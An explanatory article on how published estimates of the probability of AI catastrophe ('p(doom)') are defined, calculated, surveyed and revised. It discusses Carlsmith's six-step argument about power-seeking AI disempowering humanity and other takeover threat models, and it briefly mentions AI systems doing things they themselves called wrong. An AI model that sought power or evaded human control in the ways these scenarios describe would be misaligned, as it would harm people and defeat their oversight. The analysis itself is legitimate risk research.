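# How published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are formed, shared and revised

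## What the numbers claim and who publishes them

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power or prospects. Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, cites two examples short of extinction from Toby Ord's work: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dictatorship.

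The published figures run from almost nothing to near certainty. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer for the news site Axios, lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no number but said doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave CNN a figure of 10–20% and added that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

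The term began as slang on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, where its earliest traced use is a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler. For years it circulated mainly there and among AI researchers. It came into general use in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the risks. In October 2026 the economics columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream". He was responding to a post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

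### Degrees of belief

A p(doom) of 10% is usually a degree of belief that AI will cause a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there has never been an AI catastrophe to count.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's classic way to define a person's probability exactly. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Your probability for the event is the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% would therefore consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket on AI catastrophe.

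The betting picture also shows why these prices have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a man gives 10% to AI killing everyone, 10% to AI taking permanent control while people survive, and 15% to one or the other happening. The two outcomes exclude each other, so his last figure should be 20%. A bettor can buy the "one or the other" ticket from him for 15 cents and sell him the two separate tickets for 10 cents each. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the bettor keeps the five-cent difference. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call probabilities coherent if no Dutch book can be made against them.

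One person can put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.001% and another at 99%, and both can be coherent. To judge which is the better forecaster, most people would look at calibration, for example whether about one in ten of the events a forecaster rates at 10% happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, so it can't be done from a single estimate about AI catastrophe.

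A bet on doom also fails as a measure of someone's probability, because nobody would be around to collect. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* make the general point that a bet cannot reveal someone's probability for an event that nobody can verify. The usual solution is to ask what price the person would consider fair, without placing the bet. This preserves the definition but removes the financial incentive that might have kept the answer honest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also finds no standardised method for calculating p(doom), only individual judgements about such things as how soon powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control.

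A person may not have a single fair price for the ticket. They might pay at most ten cents to buy it but refuse to sell it for less than 25. This may partly explain why so many published estimates are ranges, though a range can also be a way to avoid commitment.

### What a complete estimate states

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years working on the problem of pundits whose predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. His solution, as Harford summarizes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and wait. Waiting doesn't help when the forecast is human extinction, but the rest of the advice still applies. Other people can interpret a p(doom) only if the speaker states the event, the deadline, the conditions assumed, and whether the number already takes other people's opinions into account.

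Speakers differ most visibly in which event they assign a probability to. Hubinger's figure was for the death of all humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's 10–25% for the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" and Bengio's 20% for an outcome that "turns out catastrophic". Either description could fit a disaster that most people survive.

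*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two ideas formally. Let C be a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome given that C has happened. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

As a made-up example, if C has a probability of 10% and humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding permanent ruin afterwards, the catastrophe contributes only 0.5 percentage points to existential risk. The last term covers routes that involve no single disaster, such as institutions gradually ceding control to machines for good. If that has a probability of 2%, the total is 2.5%. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully answer "10%" or "2.5%", depending on what the questioner meant by doom.

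An estimate can depend more on the deadline than on the size of the disaster. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post about public forecasting platforms, describes a market that gave a 44% probability to an AI disaster costing a trillion dollars before 2070. Forecasters gave a lower probability to a disaster causing $100 billion in damage or a million deaths, on a question with an earlier deadline. Changing both the event and the deadline can also bring opposing groups' estimates much closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people sceptical of AI risk gave a median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and people concerned about it gave 20%. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the same two groups gave 30% and 40%.

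The conditions attached to an estimate are easily lost when people repeat it. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, but they were asked to assume that someone had built AI able to outperform humans at every task. An unconditional forecast for a given date has to multiply that risk by the chance that such AI arrives in time. For example, a 20% risk given its arrival and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 make a 10% risk by 2050, plus any risk from weaker systems. Estimates also depend on what governments and companies do in the meantime, which people seldom mention when they give a number.

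A published probability may be an independent impression, which a person forms from their own reasoning while ignoring what others believe, or an all-things-considered estimate, which also weighs other people's views. According to the forum entry *Independent impression*, commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias worked out the distinction in the 2000s, after one of them complained that English had no accepted word for someone's opinion before they factor in everyone else's. In the best-known example, a 2024 question-and-answer session, Hinton put his independent impression above 50% and his all-things-considered estimate at 10–20%, because other people he respected were less worried. Averaging his lower figure with those people's estimates would count their opinions twice.

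### How far the event moves the number

Reports on groups of forecasters usually give a median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, or a mean, which is their sum divided by the number of answers. If five people say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.2%, with 18 of those points coming from the person who said 90%. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are often skewed in this way. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century.

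*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the ninth wave of LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answered in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same date, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The same experts' figure for "AI disaster by 2050" could therefore be accurately reported as 62% or 1%. The scenarios explain part of the difference, since the 62% forecast assumed neither slow nor rapid progress, but it is still about twelve times the figure for rapid progress.

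A study of "catastrophic" risk may be at either end of that scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds where participants see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. For each type of AI risk they knew about, the 272 experts, from 37 countries, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It also included harms not measured in deaths, such as a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy, according to the full scale printed in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*. The experts were told to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

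On that scale, the experts' mean estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. With the study's "pragmatic mitigations", the figure was 12%. Eighteen of the 24 risks reached at least 10% without new safeguards. The percentages can't be added to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and nobody asked the experts to estimate that chance.

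In money terms, a Delphi "catastrophe" starts at the same threshold as LEAP's lesser harm event. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, and they point out that their own definition is more lenient. That difference surely explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. They also report means, which a few high answers pull upwards, and acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

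| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| The same experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid (medians) |
| Delphi experts (Saeri and colleagues) | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% without new safeguards (mean) |
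| Sceptical and concerned groups (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% and 20% (medians) |

These distinctions get lost as people repeat the figures. Scribner's article shows the Delphi percentages in a bar chart under a heading about how AI would kill us all. A reader could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of extinction by 2030, when the experts were rating an event that might cause financial losses but no deaths.

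### The people behind the numbers

Most published estimates come from a few groups. Machine-learning researchers, who build and study AI systems in general, mostly answer surveys. AI safety researchers, who study how those systems could go wrong, often publish their own numbers in blog posts, on forums and on social media, sometimes with an explanation of what they mean. Executives tend to give theirs in interviews. Members of the public answer pollsters or sit on panels such as LEAP, where their median for the 50-deaths-or-$100-billion event was 35%, compared with 62% for experts.

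The remaining group, superforecasters, are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Organisers choose domain experts, by contrast, for their knowledge of the subject. The Delphi team, for instance, required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. It preferred experts because generalists lack the knowledge needed to rate 24 technical risks, but conceded that the experts' probabilities might be less well calibrated.

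The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly geopolitical. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and his fellow psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the project's success partly to its practice of placing the most accurate participants in elite teams.

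Accuracy there meant a low Brier score, which in its original form is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and the truth for each possible outcome. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a ceasefire, and therefore 30% to no ceasefire, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if the ceasefire happens and (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.3)² = 0.98 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Scores over hundreds of questions give each forecaster a track record that can be compared with others'.

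That record may not carry over to forecasts of AI catastrophe. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the questions generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and that the organisers picked ones where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A question about AI catastrophe by 2100 looks much further ahead, and many forecasters put the probability outside that range. The score also does little to separate good from bad forecasts of rare events. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0002 and one who said 20% scores 0.08, both excellent by tournament standards. Finding out whether 1% or 5% was the more accurate forecast would take something like a hundred comparable cases.

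One response is to forecast smaller disasters, which do leave a record. Tetlock is involved in a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They give that last event a probability of under 5% by 2050, reports Harford, who thinks we might well learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. That may be so, but LEAP's experts put 62% on the small event and between 1% and 5% on the vast one, and a good record of forecasting small disasters would not show how often they lead to vast ones.

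## How one person arrives at a number

People arrive at a p(doom) by multiplying the probabilities of each step in an argument, comparing AI with other dangers, gauging how frightening the situation feels to them, or adjusting toward the estimates of people they trust. Most published numbers combine several of these methods, and how a person combines them can affect the result more than their views about AI do.

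### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith estimated a probability for each step of a well-known argument for AI catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He considered only AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. The systems also had to make and carry out plans, and to understand what they could do with power over people. He called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

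Each of his probabilities is for the years up to 2070 and assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

1. Timelines, 65%. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. This came from his own forecast of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research and by expert opinion.
2. Incentives, 80%. There are strong incentives to build them. He thought planning and strategic awareness would help with many tasks, but left 20% mainly for a world where collections of specialised systems do the work.
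3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. He expected developers to struggle to control the systems' objectives. Against that, they would have decades to work on it, and ordinary testing would expose many problems.
4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some deployed systems do seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Smaller accidents might prompt a response before this happened, but he expected the least cautious developers to go ahead anyway and others to follow.
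5. Disempowerment, 40%. The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, so he didn't think one followed automatically from the other.
6. Catastrophe, 95%. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe. He admitted he hadn't thought about this one very much.

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

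The first four steps give a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure, and all six together give about 5%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six steps. When he used his lowest and highest plausible values, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

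In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. He explained why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had put 65% on APS systems arriving, so a total of 5% meant a risk of about 8% once they existed (0.05 ÷ 0.65). This implied that, if he saw machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel 92% sure that humanity would be fine. He concluded that he would be much more frightened than that. If his 65% estimate stayed the same, a total above 10% meant a risk above 15% given such systems. When the product of his six numbers conflicted with his direct judgement, he trusted the judgement more.

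### The same steps in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of their responses, including several from philosophers and AI safety researchers. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%. The median was about 3%, not far from Carlsmith's own figure. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, assigned his own probability to each step without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported a result of 3% in the Alignment Newsletter, but later thought it should be nearer 4%.

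The one-in-five-million figure came from the philosopher David Thorstad. He put alignment difficulty at 0.1%, 400 times lower than Carlsmith did, and disempowerment at 0.5%, 80 times lower. Those two estimates alone reduce the total by a factor of 32,000. Thorstad doubts the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a form strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe.

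Nate Soares, who gave the highest total, used only three steps, assigning 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty and 95% to catastrophe given the other two. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low". He expected society to respond so incompetently that it could fail even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

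Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters the same questions. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023), their median estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three steps and far lower for the last three.

| Step | Carlsmith | Daniel Kokotajlo | Ben Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters (medians) |
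|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the steps | 5% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

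Some of this disagreement is about ethics rather than the future of AI. The superforecasters gave only 40% to the last step, which Carlsmith regards as mostly an ethical question about how bad a permanent takeover by AI systems would be. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would more than double the product of their medians, to 0.5%.

### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He was one of the reviewers who worried that a person can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

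Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps can be too low, partly because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. If a forecaster never goes above 80% for any step, her estimate can be at most 51% for an argument with three steps, 26% for one with six, and 11% for one with ten, however good the evidence is.

People also forget to update as they move along the chain. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three failures has a 90% chance of happening; if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Looked at separately, every failure has a probability of 50%, and someone who multiplies those numbers gets 12.5%. The correct answer is

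$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365$$

Treating the failures as independent is a mistake. Once the first has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second should get 82% and the third 89%. Carlsmith did ask for conditional probabilities like these, but it is hard to fully imagine that step three is true while answering step four, and he listed this difficulty among the possible biases in his method.

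The estimate also depends on which outcome is assumed to need many steps. Soares thought forecasters should treat survival, not doom, as the outcome that requires many things to go right. If survival needs six successes and each has a probability of 80%, the same cautious forecaster gets a 74% chance of doom.

Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide conditions that a long one makes visible, and that some events do need many things to happen. He also tried a version with three steps, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this settled much, since by then he was used to thinking in six steps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere similarly says in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023) that a low product may mean that the method is biased or that the risk does depend on many conditions, and he would divide his probability between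 the two explanations.

The right probability for each step is also uncertain. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that if catastrophe requires many uncertain steps, low-risk worlds will outnumber high-risk ones. With two steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, the average risk is 25%, but the risk is 9% or less in three of the four possible worlds and 81% in the fourth. A person who reports 25% may therefore think the risk is probably much lower but could be very high.

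The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole argument. This gap could appear even if every forecaster were consistent, because the product of a group's medians generally isn't the median of its members' products. Kokotajlo's gap is better evidence for the objection because all the numbers are his, though his 65% may include disasters that bypass the six steps. These gaps are factors of 5 and 1.5, while the reviewers' totals differ by a factor of several million. The objection might therefore explain why a careful person says 5% and not 10%, but it can't explain Thorstad's total.

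Sceptics often complain instead that long arguments deserve little trust, whichever conclusion they support. According to *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), people worried about AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were useful at all.

### Comparisons and gut feeling

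A forecaster who distrusts long arguments can start instead from how often similar events have happened. One commenter on the forum post *AI might kill everyone* noted that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction in any decade. The commenter's own guess for humans over the next ten years was lower, at one in ten million. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is over ten thousand times the mammal rate.

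The mammal extinction rate comes from real extinctions, but none of those mammals had built machines more intelligent than themselves. Some people who worry about AI prefer to compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, supposedly because humans are more intelligent. This comparison may be a reason to worry, but it doesn't provide a percentage, and Carlsmith found it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. People will also have a good deal of control over how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

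A person can arrive at a number by direct judgement, and Carlsmith has written at length about whether to trust that judgement. When he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and 2018, he found the argument for AI risk convincing but wasn't scared by it. He couldn't picture the disaster, and when he asked someone at the office how to imagine it, he was told "whirling knives". At the time he took his calm as a sign that the argument might be wrong. Then the language models of the early 2020s alarmed him, even though he had expected roughly that kind of progress. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* he concludes that his gut feelings had lagged behind what he already knew.

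Fear can also mislead people when a danger is close. Carlsmith gives the example of a nervous flyer who knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate today for that reason. He thinks his own future reactions to AI deserve more weight than the flyer's reaction, because his future self will have seen much more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call, and his revised number depends on it.

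### A newcomer's reasoning

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, published in October, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes how he came to consider the question. He began with little fear and no step-by-step argument. Immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then set up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Gowers to join its advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

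Gowers admits that he had been avoiding the subject. He usually worried about climate change, and he was afraid of the duties that a high estimate would bring. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. Most discussions of bias in p(doom) concern people who have something to gain from a frightening number, but Gowers had a reason to avoid forming any estimate.

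Gowers sorted the arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people immediately, the next holds the standard replies, then come the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. Gowers's main argument was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments. He later read about the Hugging Face incident, an AI-driven hack of that company's servers. He also read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, within 24 hours of another mathematician giving him a copy at a conference dinner.

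This is a good way to discover that an objection already has an answer, but a less good way to arrive at a probability, because a newcomer may simply end up agreeing with whoever wrote the last reply he read. The people who hand out the books also tend to be worried about AI themselves. Carlsmith saw the same problem in his own case, because most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it. He tried to allow for this in his estimate, but only "hazily". Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

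### Adjusting for other people: Robins's two estimates

Some people try to keep other people's opinions out of their estimates. *Will AI end everything?*, a 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference, was a guide to making one's own guess, and the most common feedback was that it helped listeners think about the question without deferring. Others openly adjust their estimates to account for other people's views, as Hinton did when he went from above 50% to 10–20%. Liam Robins, who writes a newsletter, has published enough of his working to show how much such an adjustment can change an estimate.

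In 2025 Robins debated Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, who had listed eleven claims that contradict the case for doom. Robins assigned probabilities to the claims and calculated a p(doom) of about 37.5%. He thought this was far too high, so he applied several discounts for bias and outside considerations, and published 3.38%. A year later he published a higher estimate in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

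| Input | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that matches humans at most tasks (AGI) isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People would spot a misaligned AGI and stop it taking over | 20% | 30% |
| Result before outside considerations | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Discount because past predictions of doom failed | Yes | Dropped |
| Discount because developers and officials seemed calm | Yes | Dropped |
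| Weight on superforecasters | 80% | 60% |
| Published p(doom) | 3.38% | 17.42% |

He left six other probabilities unchanged and declined to quantify the last claim, that "doomerism" is bad epistemology. The totals come from a branching calculation. Humanity is safe if AGI isn't coming soon or if AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, which has a probability of 1%. Otherwise, AI could still turn out fairly harmless in four ways: it might pose no physical threat (1%), it might become moral as it becomes intelligent (15%), it might not try to conquer the universe (25%), or people might learn to align it even when it is far more intelligent than they are (20%). The chance that at least one of these holds is 49.5%, and Robins still leaves a 20% risk of doom in that case. If none holds, people survive only if they stop the AI in time (30%) or it spares them (1%).

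$$0.95 \times 0.99 \times (0.495 \times 0.20 + 0.505 \times 0.70 \times 0.99) \approx 0.422$$

Changing the inputs in turn shows the effect of each. The faster arrival of AGI raises the 2025 figure from 37.5% to 42.0%. Robins's lower confidence that intelligence brings goodness raises it to 46.9%; he had seen increasingly capable systems do things that the systems themselves described as wrong. His one optimistic change, a higher probability that danger would grow gradually and leave time to act, lowers it to 42.2%. He made this change because AI incidents had been alarming without being catastrophic, and companies and governments had begun to respond.

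Most of the rise to 17.42% came from the discounts. In 2025 he had counted the long history of failed doomsday predictions as evidence against this one. Now Robins thinks that was the wrong comparison, because most of those prophets knew little about the science they invoked. His preferred group is cases where leading experts warned that their own field might cause human extinction, and the only other member he can find is nuclear weapons. He adds that humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, since nobody could be around to observe the alternative. (The mammal rate escapes this last problem, since people can count other species' extinctions.)

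He had also reasoned that developers and officials knew the most about AI and would show alarm if they had reason to. He now calls this naive. Developers may see a danger and carry on because their competitors will, and officials may miss it or be afraid to mention it. Many insiders were also openly worried by mid-2026. Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a July statement calling for the US government to help pace the technology's progress.

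That left the superforecasters. Their median was 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, a less severe event than extinction. Robins gave them 60% of the weight, partly because their records are for short-range questions:

$$0.6 \times 0.88\% + 0.4 \times 42.22\% = 17.42\%$$

If he had combined the old 37.5% with the superforecasters' estimate in the same way, he would have got 15.5%. So about 12 of the 14 percentage points between his two published numbers come from how he treated other people's opinions and history, and only about two from his views on AI.

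The formula also makes the superforecasters' number almost irrelevant. It contributes half a percentage point, and if they had said zero he would have published 16.9%. The weight matters much more, and at last year's 80% the answer would be 9.1%. Robins mentions that he could have averaged logarithmically, which usually means averaging the logarithms of the odds. With the same 60% weight, that gives 4.9%. He says that the choice is largely arbitrary and that his error bars are wide in both directions, so the two decimal places are hard to justify.

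Carlsmith changed his estimate much less when he learned that superforecasters disagreed with him. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. He accepted that he had to lower his estimate a little, since he would have raised it if their numbers had been higher. There is no agreed rule for how much a person should adjust for such disagreement, so two people with the same views about AI could reasonably publish 5% and 17%.

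### Whether there is anything to estimate

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that no base rate, theory or track record supports probabilities of AI catastrophe. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have a theory of the atmosphere and a daily record of being right or wrong. Gold (2026) adds, in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, that when someone with Hubinger's job at Anthropic says 10%, most people without a technical background assume it is an expert estimate. Harford wonders what a sensible estimate would look like. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad now thinks his own estimate of one in five million was too high, and isn't convinced that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense.

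Robins accepts degrees of belief about events that can happen only once. This makes the numbers meaningful in principle, but not necessarily well founded. Carlsmith makes the more practical argument that people who care about the future have to act, and that their actions express a bet whether or not they state the odds. He also thinks that "5%", unlike "a significant risk", gives readers something definite to disagree with.

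People can often make a decision without settling on a p(doom). Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1%. People at 1%, 5% and 50% should all support it, and they would waste their time arguing over which of them was right. Their disagreement with someone at 0.00002% does matter, because that person should oppose the rule. Gowers estimates the value of reducing the risk without using the overall risk. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. But his result depends entirely on the 0.1%, which, like the overall risk, has no base rate.

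Setting priorities also requires comparison, so someone could agree with Carlsmith's 5% estimate and still want to know what else the money and attention devoted to AI risk could do. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to a statement, signed by prominent AI technologists, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The essay accepts that recent progress may have made extinction from AI more likely, but denies that preventing it should be a global priority.

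Harford would rather people thought through scenarios. He retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They may have got it right, but they never seriously considered that the power might go into laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with a perfectly accurate p(doom) still wouldn't know which disaster to prepare for. Scenarios would help with that, but they wouldn't show how much to spend on each one.

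### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping numerical estimates but asking for more than one. His May 2026 brief uses the example of a six-sided die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one face in six definitely has a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 Plausibility, meaning how much the evidence against the outcome leaves possible. The gap between them, 3/6, represents ignorance about the three hidden faces.

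An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. In Lohn's scheme the probability is then

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

An expert with 25% for C, 75% for N and no ignorance has a p(doom) of 25%. So does one with 0.1% for C, 0.3% for N and 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker who heard only "25%" from both could not tell that one claimed to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. A sceptic at 0.1% and a worried forecaster at 25% could even agree exactly on the evidence for catastrophe. If both put C at 0.05%, the sceptic could have 49.95% for N and the forecaster 0.15%. They would then disagree about how strong the case for safety is.

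Ignorance also affects the result of combining two opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%, higher than either expert's, because both offer evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is about 4% under one standard rule, which discards the conflict between the experts and rescales what remains. Another rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

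Lohn concedes that having several rules with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. Experts have also had more practice with probabilities than with Belief and Plausibility, so their answers about the latter two could be less accurate, and all of these numbers are attempts to quantify the unknowable. Nor does his scheme determine policy, since a Belief of 0.1% with a Plausibility of 99.7% might lead one government to do nothing and another to ban the technology. He recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, and then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

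## Surveys of researchers and who answers them

Most AI researchers have never published a p(doom), so finding out what the field thinks means asking them. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its most quoted result is that the median researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The usual source for that figure is the October 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account of that round by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2025, when Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon".

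### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace's team started with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round had gone to half the authors at two conferences and drawn 738 responses.

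Survey organisers who recruit from author lists don't have to decide who is an expert. But a doctoral student with one accepted paper then gets the same weight as a famous professor, and the survey leaves out people who publish elsewhere.

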